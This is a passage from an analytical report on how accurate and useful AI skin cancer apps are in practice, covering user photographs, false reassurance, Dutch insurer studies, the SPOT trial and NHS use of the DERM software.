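An easier method is to keep the photographs from a finished study and run each new version of the app on them. Because both versions are tested on the same lesions, chance differences between groups of patients don't affect the comparison, and fewer cancers are needed. Udrea and colleagues did part of this when they ran their 2019 algorithm on the Munich melanomas, but they left out the harmless moles. A proper comparison would include every lesion and report both the cancers that only the new version catches and those that only the old one caught.

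The developers should not hold the photographs, since they could gradually fit the software to them. A hospital could keep the photographs and run the tests itself. Tests on stored photographs cannot detect a fault in a new camera screen or quality check, so a release that changes either needs a new trial with people using the app on phones, though a fairly small one might be enough. If Ghent has kept its photographs, it could test the claim of about 90% by running the current version on them and publishing the specificity with the result.

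## What changes when an untrained user takes the photograph and reads the result

Hospital tests of these apps measure only whether the software classifies a photograph correctly. At home, the user also has to choose the right lesion, get a usable picture, understand the result and act on it. Small failures at each step add up. If people with skin cancer had a 90% chance each of choosing the right lesion, getting a usable picture, receiving a warning and acting on it, only about 66 in 100 would reach a doctor. Most of the evidence comes from separate studies of one or two steps, and some of those studies tested tools other than skin cancer apps.

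### Which lesion the user picks

Fan, Mattson and Twigg (2024), in *Direct-to-Patient Mobile Teledermoscopy*, studied 24 patients who were due for a full skin examination at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco. Half had already had skin cancer. The researchers gave each patient a dermatoscope for their phone and asked them to photograph one to three lesions that worried them. The patients photographed 56 lesions, and dermatologists who then examined them in person judged none malignant. But the full examination found other suspicious lesions on two patients, and a biopsy showed that one of these lesions was a basal cell carcinoma.

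An app that rated all 56 photographs correctly would still have missed the only confirmed cancer, because none of them showed it. One case is too few to estimate how often this happens, and the limit of three lesions may have stopped some patients from photographing more.

Two Australian-led trials also compared self-examination with examination by a clinician. In one, *A pilot trial of mobile, patient-performed teledermoscopy* (2015), Manahan, Soyer and colleagues asked 58 people aged 50 to 64 to check their own skin and photograph lesions with a phone dermatoscope. Sensitivity ranged from 42% to 82%, depending on the method of analysis, and Manahan and colleagues warned that consumers may overlook lesions.

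The second trial, which Janda, Horsham and colleagues published in 2020, randomly assigned 234 adults at high risk to check their skin with or without a phone dermatoscope. MDedge's *Summaries of Must-Read Clinical Literature, Guidelines, and FDA Actions* reports that people with the device found 75% of the suspicious lesions, while people using only their eyes found 88%. The device may have distracted its users or made them too confident about dismissing a lesion. None of these three studies used an algorithm to rate the lesions, but an app user also has to decide what to photograph.

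### SkinScreener in the clinic and at home

Two teams at the Medical University of Graz tested SkinScreener, an app from the Austrian company medaia. *New AI-algorithms on smartphones to detect skin cancer in a clinical setting* (Kränke, Tripolt-Droschl and colleagues, 2023) used photographs taken by dermatologists, and *Assessment of a Smartphone-Based Neural Network Application for the Risk Assessment* (Kränke, Efferl and colleagues, 2025) used photographs taken by the app's users. The counts in the table are calculated from the published results.

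| | Clinic | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the lesion | Dermatologists | Users |
| Who took the photograph | A dermatologist, from about 15 cm | Users |
| Lesions | 552, from 92 patients | 1,428 |
| Reference standard | Histology for fewer than one in seven, two dermatologists' diagnosis for the rest | Three dermatologists looking at the photographs |
| Sensitivity | 96.4% (214 of 222) | 76.9% (236 of 307) |
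| Specificity | 94.85% (313 of 330) | 80.9% (907 of 1,121) |

The clinic study tested two algorithms, and the better one achieved the 96.4% sensitivity. Of the 222 lesions it was supposed to flag, only 87 were cancers, including 13 melanomas. The others were 43 actinic keratoses and 92 dysplastic moles, which look irregular but are mostly harmless. Counting only cancers would lower the sensitivity to 95.4% (83 of 87), and the algorithm flagged all 13 melanomas. A larger concern is that the dermatologists chose the lesions and deliberately included some clearly benign ones, which made the test easier.

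At home, the app's sensitivity was 19.5 percentage points lower and its specificity 14 points lower. Of the 307 lesions that the panel thought a dermatologist should see, the app rated 71 "low risk", meaning that no action is needed. Kränke and colleagues nonetheless concluded in 2025 that such apps are "reliable for use by non-professionals", which is hard to reconcile with the app missing nearly one in four of these lesions.

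The 76.9% measures agreement with dermatologists rather than sensitivity for cancer, as in the SkinVision tests that relied on dermatologists' opinions. The three dermatologists here saw only the photographs. Working separately, they all chose the same risk class for only 63% of the lesions, so some of the app's 71 "misses" were probably borderline cases.

The senior dermatologist on the panel took a second look at 71 lesions on which the app and the panel had disagreed, this time knowing the app's result, and agreed with the app on 22. Accepting his changes would raise the app's sensitivity to 83%. But he did not recheck the lesions that both had rated harmless, which could have lowered the sensitivity, so the researchers were right to keep 76.9% as their main result.

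### How much the photograph explains

Kränke and colleagues suggested that picture quality might explain the fall in performance, because users' photographs were more often overexposed or showed scratches and other marks. This is plausible. *Store-and-Forward Images in Teledermatology*, a review of remote skin assessment, cites studies in which about 10% to 40% of patients' photographs were of low quality, compared with 5% to 20% of those taken by trained clinicians.

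However, the SkinScreener home study left out the worst pictures. It excluded out-of-focus photographs, people with the two darkest skin types, and lesions that were under hair, in skin folds, on sunburned skin or next to the nose, ears, eyes or nails. Philipp Efferl, who worked for medaia during the study, checked a random sample of 1,567 images by hand and removed 139. The figures therefore describe fairly good home photographs. They don't show what happens to people whose pictures fail, and neither do the results from the skin cancer day at which SkinVision could not analyse 45% of lesions.

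The two SkinScreener studies differed in more than who took the photographs. The clinic patients were 66 years old on average, while the researchers thought the app's users were mostly younger, with little sun damage. The users chose which lesions to photograph, and the studies used different reference standards. Any of these differences could have affected the figures.

A study of another system suggests that the mix of skin conditions can matter more than who takes the photograph. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google model on 2,500 cases from clinics around San Francisco. The correct diagnosis was among the model's top three suggestions for 71% of cases with patients' photographs and 74% of those with clinicians'. When the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix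 of conditions in the model's training data, the figures rose to 79% and 84%. This increase of eight to ten percentage points was larger than the gap between patients' and clinicians' photographs, which was three points before resampling and five after.

In that study, the patients' doctors were consulting a dermatologist about them, and the model received up to six photographs and a medical history for each case. Someone using a mole app alone gets less help. The cases also covered skin complaints in general, many of them rashes. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a better camera or clearer instructions would make an app as accurate at home as it is in a clinic.

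Some people can't get a result even with help. *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot study of SkinVision at three Dutch general practices. Of the 50 patients, 22 managed the app unaided and 24 needed help from a researcher, friend or relative, usually because the lesion was in an awkward place. For the other four, even the researcher could not get a result. Two of these lesions were around the ear under hair, and two had so little pigment that the app could not distinguish them from normal skin.

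The 44% who managed alone may be an underestimate for the app's actual customers. Many of the 19 patients who took part at the practice did so because they found the technology difficult, and 18 of them needed the researcher's help, compared with two of the 31 who took part from home. But older people, who have most of the skin cancers, are more likely to struggle with an app.

### Naming the condition and choosing what to do

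The user must then make sense of what the screen shows. Rory Sayres and colleagues at Google tested this in a randomised experiment that *JAMA Dermatology* published in April 2026. The participants were 2,345 Americans who had looked for information about a skin problem in the previous year. Each judged five cases, drawn from 127 patients of a remote dermatology service, for a total of 11,725 evaluations, according to *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026).

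Sayres and Liu (2026) describe the three groups in *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*. The first group used web searches or any other resources they normally would. The second saw three to seven possible conditions suggested by a prototype AI tool, with textbook pictures and information about symptoms and treatment. The third used the same screens, but the suggestions secretly came from a panel of dermatologists, to imitate an AI that is always right. The table gives the results from Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026), with the third row calculated from the first two.

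| Share of evaluations | Web search | AI suggestions | Dermatologists' suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant named a condition | 41.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Named it correctly | 7.9% | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| Named a wrong condition | 33.4% | 39.5% | 25.6% |
| Chose the right next step | 60.1% | No significant change | 63.0% |

The AI nearly tripled how often participants named the right condition, but it also made them more willing to guess, so they named the wrong condition more often too. Better suggestions would fix only part of this, because even when dermatologists supplied the suggestions, participants named the right condition only 36% of the time.

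For someone with a possible cancer, naming the condition matters less than deciding to see a doctor. The dermatologists' suggestions improved the choice of next step by about three percentage points, while the AI's made no significant difference. With the AI, 30% of choices were less urgent than a dermatologist would have advised, compared with 27% in the web search group, a small increase in a dangerous kind of error.

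These results apply only partly to skin cancer apps. Google's tool was designed to let users decide what to do, whereas SkinVision and SkinScreener give a recommendation on whether to see a doctor, which should be easier to follow. The participants were also judging other people's skin and imagining that it was their own. They couldn't feel the lesion or remember how it had changed, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. A real patient would know more about the lesion and might be more cautious.

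In a smaller study, *Navigating Skin Concerns with AI* (Sayres, Devon-Sand and colleagues, 2025), 110 people in California with skin problems of their own used an app and then talked to a clinician. The app made them better at naming their condition, and they relied heavily on finding an example picture that looked like their skin. An earlier report on 75 participants from the same project, *Bridging the Gap Between Community, Academia, and Industry* (Devon-Sand, Siegel and colleagues), found no significant change in how worried people were or what they planned to do next. Neither result comes from a comparison with people who had no app, but both are consistent with the larger experiment.

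### Chatbots and the people using them

An Oxford experiment found a larger drop in performance when people used the software themselves, although it tested chatbots with written cases instead of photographs. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Participants had to list the conditions that might be responsible and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use.

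When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at identifying conditions.

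In a sample of 30 conversation transcripts, 16 began with a message that left out symptoms needed for a correct answer. Across all the conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their rate when given the full scenario. Users often left the correct suggestion out of their final answer. They had an average of 2.2 possible conditions to choose from and were poor at telling which were right.

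Taking a photograph avoids some of the difficulty users have in describing symptoms to a chatbot, because they don't have to put the lesion into words. But photographing the wrong lesion has the same effect as leaving out the main symptom. A single risk rating is easier to act on than a list of diagnoses, so a skin cancer app would probably lose less accuracy than a chatbot does when the user interprets the result.

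The experiment took place in 2024, and current chatbots are much more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but thought it unclear whether people using them would. When they replaced the human participants with simulated ones, the simulated users did better, and their results did not reliably predict which scenarios people would find hard, so a developer can't replace a user trial with simulated users.

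### What a low-risk result does to a doctor's appointment

False reassurance happens when an app calls a cancer low risk, so the person delays seeing a doctor. The Dutch pilot has come closest to measuring this. Its patients had all contacted their GP about a suspicious lesion and used SkinVision before the consultation. The researchers then asked them how the result would affect their need for the visit.

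Of the 35 patients with a benign lesion, 28 received a low-risk rating from the app, and 15 of those 28 (54%) said they would cancel their GP visit. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anything from about a third to almost three-quarters. The app flagged nine of the ten cancers and premalignant lesions (90%, although the paper reports 90.9%). The one it missed was an actinic keratosis, and that patient said they would have gone to the GP anyway.

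Smak Gregoor and colleagues note that the average Dutch GP has about 177 consultations a year for benign skin lesions. If every patient used the app first and then did what the pilot patients said they would, the GP would have about 76 fewer of these visits a year.

But someone whose cancer the app has missed sees the same message as someone with a harmless mole. If both react alike, about half of the people with missed cancers would also cancel their GP visit. The table shows the result for 2,000 patients who have contacted a GP, of whom 100 have skin cancer. That share is close to the pilot's, which found two cancers among 45 patients with a final diagnosis. Every row assumes the pilot's specificity of 80%, so about 810 people with harmless lesions cancel in each.

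| Sensitivity | Cancers rated low risk | People with cancer who cancel | Needless visits avoided per cancer left at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (Dutch pilot) | 10 | 5 | About 150 |
| 87% (SkinVision in Rotterdam) | 13 | 7 | About 120 |
| 77% (SkinScreener at home) | 23 | 12 | About 65 |

These figures are rough because all three sensitivities include premalignant lesions and the last comes from a panel's opinion. Some people who cancel would go later, when the lesion grew or bled, but the delay could be serious for a melanoma.

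The GP would also have missed some of the cancers. In the pilot, GPs who did not know the app's result correctly classified eight of the ten cancers and premalignant lesions. At that rate, they would have caught five or six of the seven in the middle row. After seeing the app's ratings, the GPs changed their treatment plan for five patients. One change led a dermatologist to diagnose a premalignant lesion, and another led to the needless removal of a seborrhoeic keratosis.

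The table also leaves out people who would never have contacted a doctor. A false low-risk result does them little harm, because they weren't going to have the lesion checked anyway, and a correct warning might send them to a GP in time. Whether an app does more good than harm therefore depends partly on how many of its users would otherwise have made an appointment. The pilot can't show this because it recruited only people who had already made one.

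### Trust in a dermatologist's supervision

One proposed safeguard is to have a dermatologist check the app's advice. In *Effect Of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust*, Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects users in an online experiment with 879 Dutch adults from a hospital's patient panel. Each participant saw four simulated app results, which gave a high or low risk rating and came from either AI alone or AI and a dermatologist together. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to imagine using the app out of either concern or curiosity.

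Average trust was 76.9 out of 100 when a dermatologist was involved and 65.7 when the advice came from AI alone. The odds that participants intended to follow the advice were 1.7 times higher with a dermatologist. These odds were also 2.9 times higher for a high-risk result than for a low-risk one, and this effect was stronger among participants imagining they were worried.

More trust is useful when the advice is right, but it can do harm when an app misses a cancer, because a user who trusts a low-risk result is less likely to see a doctor. If supervision increased the odds of cancelling in the Dutch pilot by the same factor of 1.7, the share of patients who would stay at home after a low-risk result would rise from 54% to 66%. The dermatologist would then have to catch about one in five of the cancers the app missed just to keep the number of people who stay at home with cancer from rising.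 A good dermatologist might well catch more, but the experiment measured trust, not accuracy. The effect of supervision may also be smaller for low-risk results, since Swain and colleagues found the benefit particularly for high-risk ones.

Both Dutch studies recorded what people said they would do. Patients in the pilot could say they would cancel an appointment without having to cancel it, and someone who felt reassured in front of a researcher might start to worry again that night. Others might say they would still go and then not go. There was one real decision in the pilot. A patient who had already used the app on their own and received a low-risk rating declined to join the study because they no longer saw a reason to visit the GP. Marlies Wakkee, who led the research, said at a 2026 conference that her team was now studying what people actually do after a low-risk result, according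 to The Hospitalist.

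## What happened when Dutch insurers gave the app to their members

Dutch health insurers began paying for SkinVision in 2019, and their records show what people with the app did in practice. Researchers at Erasmus MC used these records to compare people who chose the app with similar people who did not. They then ran a trial, SPOT, that randomly assigned who got free access. In both studies, people with the app received more care for harmless lesions. Only the first study found a clear increase in diagnoses of cancer and premalignant lesions, and that increase could have arisen because its users had chosen the app themselves.

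### Two million invitations, 21,000 users

The insurer CZ and SkinVision announced their agreement in May 2019. SkinVision's press release (2019) gave the app's sensitivity as 95%, compared with 75% for a dermatologist. It quoted the company's chief executive, Erik de Heus, as "convinced that the results will have a significant impact". Other Dutch insurers also reimbursed the app.

Few members took up the offer. The figures below come from *AI en apps voor het herkennen van huidkanker in de praktijk* ("AI and apps for recognising skin cancer in practice"), a 2025 talk by Smak Gregoor, the doctor who led the first study.

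| Step | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| CZ invited them | 2,213,212 | 100% |
| They installed the app | 47,879 | 2.2% |
| They used it | 23,190 | 1.0% |
| They got at least one rating | 20,777 | 0.9% |
| They stayed with CZ, so the study could follow them | 18,960 | 0.9% |

More than half of those who installed the app never used it, and one in ten of those who did never got a rating from the software. The users' average age was 48, which is young for skin cancer.

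SkinVision's dermatologists also checked the photographs and could send a correction within 48 hours. They raised 2.8% of the software's low-risk ratings to high risk and lowered 34% of its high-risk ratings. CZ's members therefore had human review, unlike the patients in the hospital accuracy tests.

### The claims study

In *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, Smak Gregoor and colleagues matched each of the 18,960 users to three CZ members who had not used the app, 56,880 in all, by age, sex, socio-economic status, area, other illnesses and history of skin cancer. They compared the two groups' insurance claims over a year. These claims record the type of condition a dermatologist treated but not the stage of a cancer.

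| | App users | Matched non-users |
|---|---|---|
| People with a claim for a premalignant or malignant lesion | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| People with a claim for a mole or other benign growth | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Biopsies and excisions by GPs, per 1,000 people | 75 | 34 |
| Hospital excisions of benign lesions, per 1,000 people | 20 | 5 |
| Dermatology costs per person | €64.97 | €43.09 |

For every 1,000 people, the app group had 14 more with a premalignant or malignant claim and 42 more with a benign one. If the app caused both differences, three more people received care for something harmless for every extra detection.

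Smak Gregoor and colleagues calculated that each extra detection cost €2,567. The difference in dermatology costs accounts for only about €1,500 of this, and the rest is presumably the price of the app, which their formula includes. They estimated that even a perfectly accurate app would cost €1,119 per extra detection, because the app and the treatment of what it finds would still cost money.

The researchers compare their figure with about €4,141 per extra skin cancer for an Australian awareness campaign, and €2,323 per extra cancer or premalignant lesion when American dermatologists examined the whole body. The Australian comparison makes the app look better than it should, because about a third of the claims counted as detections among its users were for premalignant lesions such as actinic keratoses, which the researchers say are less important to find early.

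On its *For Healthcare Professionals* page, SkinVision summarises the study as "+32%" in premalignant and malignant claims. It leaves out the benign claims, which were about 250% higher among users.

### How worry could produce both increases

A person who notices a changing spot is more likely to download a skin cancer app and to see a doctor. The researchers could match people on age and postcode, but the insurer had no record of who was worried about a mole. App users could therefore have more claims of both kinds even if the app had no effect.

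Suppose that 70% of the users had a spot that worried them, compared with 10% of the non-users. Suppose also that over a year 8% of worried people have a benign claim and 6.7% have a premalignant or malignant one, while for everyone else the figures are 1% and 4.4%. An app that changed nothing would then produce these results:

| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Benign claim | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Premalignant or malignant claim | 6.0% | 4.6% |

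These match the published percentages, so the claims data are consistent with the app having had no effect. The example does not show that it had none, because the inputs are invented.

Users who got only low-risk ratings also seem to have been worried. They were twice as likely as their matched controls to have a benign claim (3.5% against 1.7%), although neither the software nor a dermatologist had told them to see a doctor. Swain and colleagues think the app failed to reassure them. Some may have gone to the doctor about a different lesion, or made the appointment before they opened the app.

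The study may also have counted claims that came before the person first used the app. The paper describes its follow-up both as the first 12 months of free access and as claims registered during 2019, and it mentions no rule that a claim had to come after the user's first photograph. Someone who had a melanoma removed in the spring and then downloaded the app to check their other moles might therefore count as a detection.

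The researchers looked for differences that the matching had missed by comparing claims for unrelated conditions such as varicose veins. The rates were similar, at 5.3% among users and 4.9% among non-users, so users were not visiting dermatologists more often about everything. But this comparison could not detect whether users worried more about their moles. Among users with a high-risk rating, unrelated claims were also more common than among their controls (6.0% against 4.9%), which suggests that the matching was imperfect.

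High-risk ratings probably sent some people to a doctor. Users who received one had a claim for a benign lesion six times as often as their controls (9.9% against 1.6%), and a claim for a premalignant or malignant lesion about one and a half times as often. However, the same pattern would appear if the app had flagged odd-looking spots that people were already going to show a doctor.

Counts of diagnoses among users are even weaker evidence because they have no comparison group. The British insurer Medicash (2024) announced that SkinVision had identified its 1,000th case of skin cancer among policyholders. The app may have led to an early diagnosis for some of those people, but the count also includes those who would have seen a doctor without it.

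### The SPOT trial

Random assignment solves the problem of worry by spreading worried people evenly between the groups. Randomized trials are rare in this field. A European review of dermatology apps found only five, according to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps* (2026).

The Erasmus MC team ran the SPOT trial with DSW, a non-profit insurer in the Rotterdam region, and reported it in *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT*, a preprint from November 2025. No journal appears to have published it by early December 2026. DSW and SkinVision funded the trial, but the researchers initiated and designed it.

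About 226,000 adults were invited, and 19,009 joined between August and December 2021. The researchers randomly assigned them in a 3:2 ratio. The 11,473 people in the app group got free access to SkinVision for a year, and the 7,536 in the control group got usual care. Everyone knew which group they were in. The main analysis was by intention to treat, so it counted everyone in the app group, whether or not they opened the app.

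The researchers expected the app to increase skin cancer diagnoses and reduce claims for benign lesions, according to the trial's entry in the Dutch research register Onderzoek met Mensen. The second prediction was reasonable, since someone who got a low-risk result might decide not to see a doctor.

| First 12 months | App group | Control group | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
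| People with skin cancer | 305 (2.7%) | 171 (2.3%) | 0.4 points (-0.07 to 0.85) |
| People with a claim for a benign lesion | 443 (3.9%) | 198 (2.6%) | 1.3 points (0.7 to 1.7) |
| Mean cost per person | €63 | €47 | €16 |

Benign claims went up instead of down. The difference of 1.3 percentage points means one extra person with a benign claim for every 77 offered the app (plausible range 59 to 143). The raw counts imply a slightly smaller difference, one in 81. The app group also had more surgery.

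The skin cancer result is uncertain. The best estimate is that about 40 more people were diagnosed for every 10,000 offered the app, but the interval runs from seven fewer to 85 more. If the best estimate is right, the additional spending would be roughly €4,000 per extra person diagnosed. In a talk a month after the preprint, Wakkee, who led the trial, gave slightly different totals of 304 and 180, which would reduce the difference to about 30 per 10,000.

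Wakkee told a 2026 conference that the team was "a bit flabbergasted" because it had expected more skin cancer diagnoses in the app group, according to MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*. MDedge's statement that people with the app were "no more likely" to be diagnosed is too strong, because the result is compatible with a 37% increase. The preprint's phrase "modest trend" instead suggests an increase. The trial was too small to distinguish a useful gain from no gain.

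### Fifty-five melanomas

SPOT recorded few cases of melanoma, the skin cancer for which early detection matters most. Wakkee's slides list 31 people with a melanoma in the app group and 24 in the control group. The rates reported at the conference were 0.26% and 0.31%, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.68). Based on the slides' counts, offering the app could have done anything from halving melanoma diagnoses to increasing them by about 45%.

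The melanomas in the app group were slightly thinner, with a median Breslow thickness (how deep the tumour has grown into the skin) of 0.5 mm against 0.65 mm. Thinner melanomas are less likely to have spread, so this is SPOT's closest measure of a health benefit. With so few cases, however, chance could easily have produced the difference (P = 0.55).

Most of the cancers were basal cell carcinomas, found in 2.0% of the app group and 1.9% of the control group. The largest relative difference was in squamous cell carcinoma, which was found in 52 people in the app group and 21 in the control group. Allowing for the sizes of the groups, the app group had about 20 more people with squamous cell carcinoma than expected, nine more with basal cell carcinoma, and five or six fewer with melanoma, so melanoma did not contribute to the apparent gain in skin cancer detection.

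### Why the trial found no clear gain in cancer diagnoses

During the year, 6.7% of the people who joined SPOT had a claim for a premalignant or malignant lesion, 2.8 times the rate among the 207,090 people who did not respond to the invitation. Wakkee's slides suggest that many already had a skin cancer when they signed up, which makes sense if an invitation to a skin cancer study appeals most to people with a suspicious spot.

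Both groups contained such volunteers, so their presence alone does not explain why the groups had similar results. More cancers should also have made a difference between them easier to detect. But the app could have added little if the volunteers were about to see a doctor anyway.

Wakkee thinks the trial may also have motivated people in the control group to get their skin checked, which her slides call "activation bias". They knew that the study was about skin cancer, and the researchers told them to visit their GP about any lesion that worried them. This is plausible, but the comparison with non-responders cannot confirm it, because people who were already worried would have a high rate of claims with or without a prompt. Comparing the volunteers' claims before and after they joined would help to separate the effect of the trial from that of existing worry.

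If Wakkee is right, the advice to see a GP may have worked about as well as the app, and it would have been cheaper, at least for the insurer. A trial with a third group that got neither would test this, and the researchers could follow that group through insurance records without contacting its members.

Low use of the app would shrink any measured effect. Most of CZ's members who installed it did not use it, though people who volunteer for a trial are probably more likely to. If only half the app group used it, the effect among users would be about twice as large as in the table. But the same correction would double the increase in benign claims, so accounting for low use would not improve the balance between the two. The clear rise in benign claims also shows that enough people used the app for it to make a difference.

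People may also have preferred to see a doctor. A survey of 1,953 people within a Dutch randomised trial found that the median participant would pay €5 for an AI skin check and €50 for a visit to a dermatologist, according to European Medical Journal's *AI Skin Cancer Detection Apps Gain Value with Dermatologist Input*.

A year of follow-up is short, and the results of a longer one are hard to predict. If the app mainly brings forward diagnoses that would have happened anyway, the control group will catch up and the gap will close. If it finds melanomas before they spread, the benefit would appear later, as fewer thick melanomas and fewer deaths. Cancers that the app wrongly rated low risk would also tend to be diagnosed after the first year.

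Limited accuracy explains the extra benign claims well. It explains the cancer result less well, because the app flagged more than four in five cancers in hospital tests. False reassurance, the risk that Smak Gregoor and colleagues raised in their pilot, could still have offset some of the gain.

The most likely explanations seem to be chance and the control group's readiness to see a doctor, and both may have contributed. The results also suggest that the claims study overstated the app's effect. Both studies measured the share of people with a premalignant or malignant claim. In Wakkee's slides, this share was 7.1% in the app group and 6.6% in the control group. The difference is compatible with an increase of up to about 20%, less than the 30% in the claims study. Benign claims were 1.5 times as common in the app group as in the control group, compared with 3.5 times as common among CZ's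 users. Some of this reduction comes from counting people who never opened the app, but much of it probably comes from removing the effect of worry.

### Whom to offer the app

The SPOT researchers concluded that, with the app's current accuracy, nationwide use is "not the most optimal strategy". They suggested that offering it to people at higher risk might better balance benefits and harms. Skin cancer is more common in this group, so warnings would more often be correct, but little evidence supports the idea.

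Skin cancer was common among the SPOT volunteers, and offering them the app had no clear benefit. In the claims study, 885 users had a history of cancer or premalignant lesions, and they had slightly fewer malignant claims than their matched controls (odds ratio 0.83). This comparison is open to the same doubts as the rest of that study. People with such a history may also already have regular check-ups, which would leave the app little to find.

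Wakkee's slides also describe a randomised trial of a different technology, 3D whole-body photography, in people at high risk of melanoma. The photography group had more biopsies and excisions of benign lesions, an average of 2.01 compared with 1.39, and fewer melanomas, 24 compared with 43. Extra checking does not guarantee that more cancer will be found, even in people at high risk.

Another option is to give the app to people who have already decided to see a GP, as the pilot did, with the same trade-off between avoided visits and missed cancers. Wakkee's team is studying this use. The nearly 3,000 Dutch GPs who use the Medicom record system can already add SkinVision's check to their digital systems, according to ICT&health's *AI-huidcheck beschikbaar voor bijna 3.000 huisartsen* ("AI skin check available to nearly 3,000 GPs").

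In SPOT's second phase, the control group also got a year of free access, followed by two years in which the researchers only track records. Given when people joined, this follow-up should have ended around December 2025. According to the register entry, the researchers plan to link the app's ratings to the national pathology database and count the melanomas it missed within two years. This would be valuable because accuracy studies have struggled to find the cancers that an app wrongly rates as harmless.

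The second phase will provide weaker evidence on whether the app improves health, because both groups had been offered it after the first year. A later comparison can only show the effect of getting it a year earlier.

### Why an accurate app may not improve health

Sensitivity is the share of photographed cancers that the app flags. The app improves someone's health only if they use it, it leads to an earlier diagnosis than they would otherwise have had, and the earlier treatment works better than later treatment would have.

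If 1,000 people with an undiagnosed skin cancer were offered the app, about ten would use it at CZ's rate of uptake. The true number would probably be higher, since people with a suspicious spot have more reason to try it. An app with 87% sensitivity, the Rotterdam figure, would flag about nine of the ten. If two-thirds of those nine would have gone to a doctor just as soon without it, the app would bring forward three diagnoses out of 1,000.

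Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly change this. Raising uptake to 50% at the same sensitivity would lead to about 145 earlier diagnoses, but it would also multiply the false warnings. Developers have concentrated on sensitivity, the part they control, but it may be one of the smaller obstacles in a national rollout.

An earlier diagnosis also helps some patients much more than others. Catching a fast-growing melanoma a few months sooner can save a life. For most basal cell carcinomas, it means a smaller operation. Some early melanomas would never have caused harm, and finding one leaves the patient with a scar, years of check-ups and no benefit. Accuracy studies and SPOT's tally of skin cancers count all three as correct results.

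SPOT's main outcome was the amount of care people received for skin lesions. A trial that measured health by counting thick melanomas or deaths would have to be much larger, because these are far less common. Suppose five in 10,000 people in the control group develop a melanoma thicker than 1 mm each year and, optimistically, the app halves this number. A one-year trial would need about 94,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At SPOT's response rate, the researchers would have to invite more than two million people, about as many as CZ invited in 2019.

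## Skin cancer software used by clinicians in the NHS

When a consumer app misses a cancer, the fault may lie with the algorithm or with how people use it at home. DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, helps separate these causes because it does a similar job in much more controlled conditions. Trained staff take the photographs, a GP has already judged the lesion suspicious, and a dermatologist reviews every lesion that the software flags or cannot assess. By October 2026, 25 NHS trusts in England were using DERM and all 18 trusts in the South East were starting to adopt it, according to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026).

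### What happens to a referred patient

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) describes the usual route. A GP refers the patient to the urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer. At an imaging clinic, a medical photographer, nurse or healthcare assistant photographs the lesion through a dermatoscope attached to a smartphone. DERM then gives the lesion one of seven labels, from melanoma to benign. A lesion with features of more than one type gets the most serious of those labels.

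A patient whose lesions are all benign can leave the urgent pathway, with advice on what to watch for. An NHS dermatologist reviews the photographs of everyone else and decides what to do next. About 94% of urgent skin referrals turn out not to be cancer, so safely discharging even some of these patients would free many appointments.

The clinic staff also decide whether DERM can assess the lesion. They exclude lesions wider than 15 mm, open ulcers, lesions under nails or on the palms and soles, and anything partly hidden by hair, a tattoo or a scar. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covered 14,500 patients at trusts in Birmingham and West Suffolk. DERM did not assess about a quarter of them, and their cases went straight to a dermatologist, whereas a consumer whose photograph fails may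 get no assessment.

### Sensitivity in routine use

The largest set of results comes from *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 poster from Vienna by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues. It covers 150,854 patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025. All six authors worked for Skin Analytics. They do not name the device, but it is evidently DERM. They describe a Skin Analytics product with a CE mark in Class III, the highest risk class, and DERM has that mark. The company also reports the poster's main figures as DERM's in *Helping more people survive skin cancer*.

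| Type of lesion | Lesions | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Missed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, including in situ | 1,889 | 96.9% (96.1% to 97.6%) | 59 |
| Invasive melanoma only | Not reported | 98.1% (97.1% to 98.8%) | |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 98.1% (97.5% to 98.6%) | 44 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 97.9% (97.5% to 98.2%) | 114 |
| Premalignant lesions | 2,651 | 94.6% (93.7% to 95.4%) | 143 |

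The sensitivities for the three cancers are roughly 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the 83% to 87% that hospital teams measured for SkinVision, and they are based on far more cases. They do not cover all patients, though. DERM assessed 116,419 lesions, so at least 34,000 of the patients (23%) had no lesion assessed. Of the lesions it did assess, 22% had no confirmed diagnosis.

Skin Analytics also promotes DERM's negative predictive value, the share of cleared lesions that are not cancer, which was 99.5% for all skin cancers and 99.9% for melanoma. The melanoma figure is less impressive than it sounds. Only 2.1% of the lesions with a confirmed diagnosis were melanomas, so software that cleared every lesion would have scored 97.9% for melanoma.

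### Why DERM clears 87% of some harmless lesions and 24% of others

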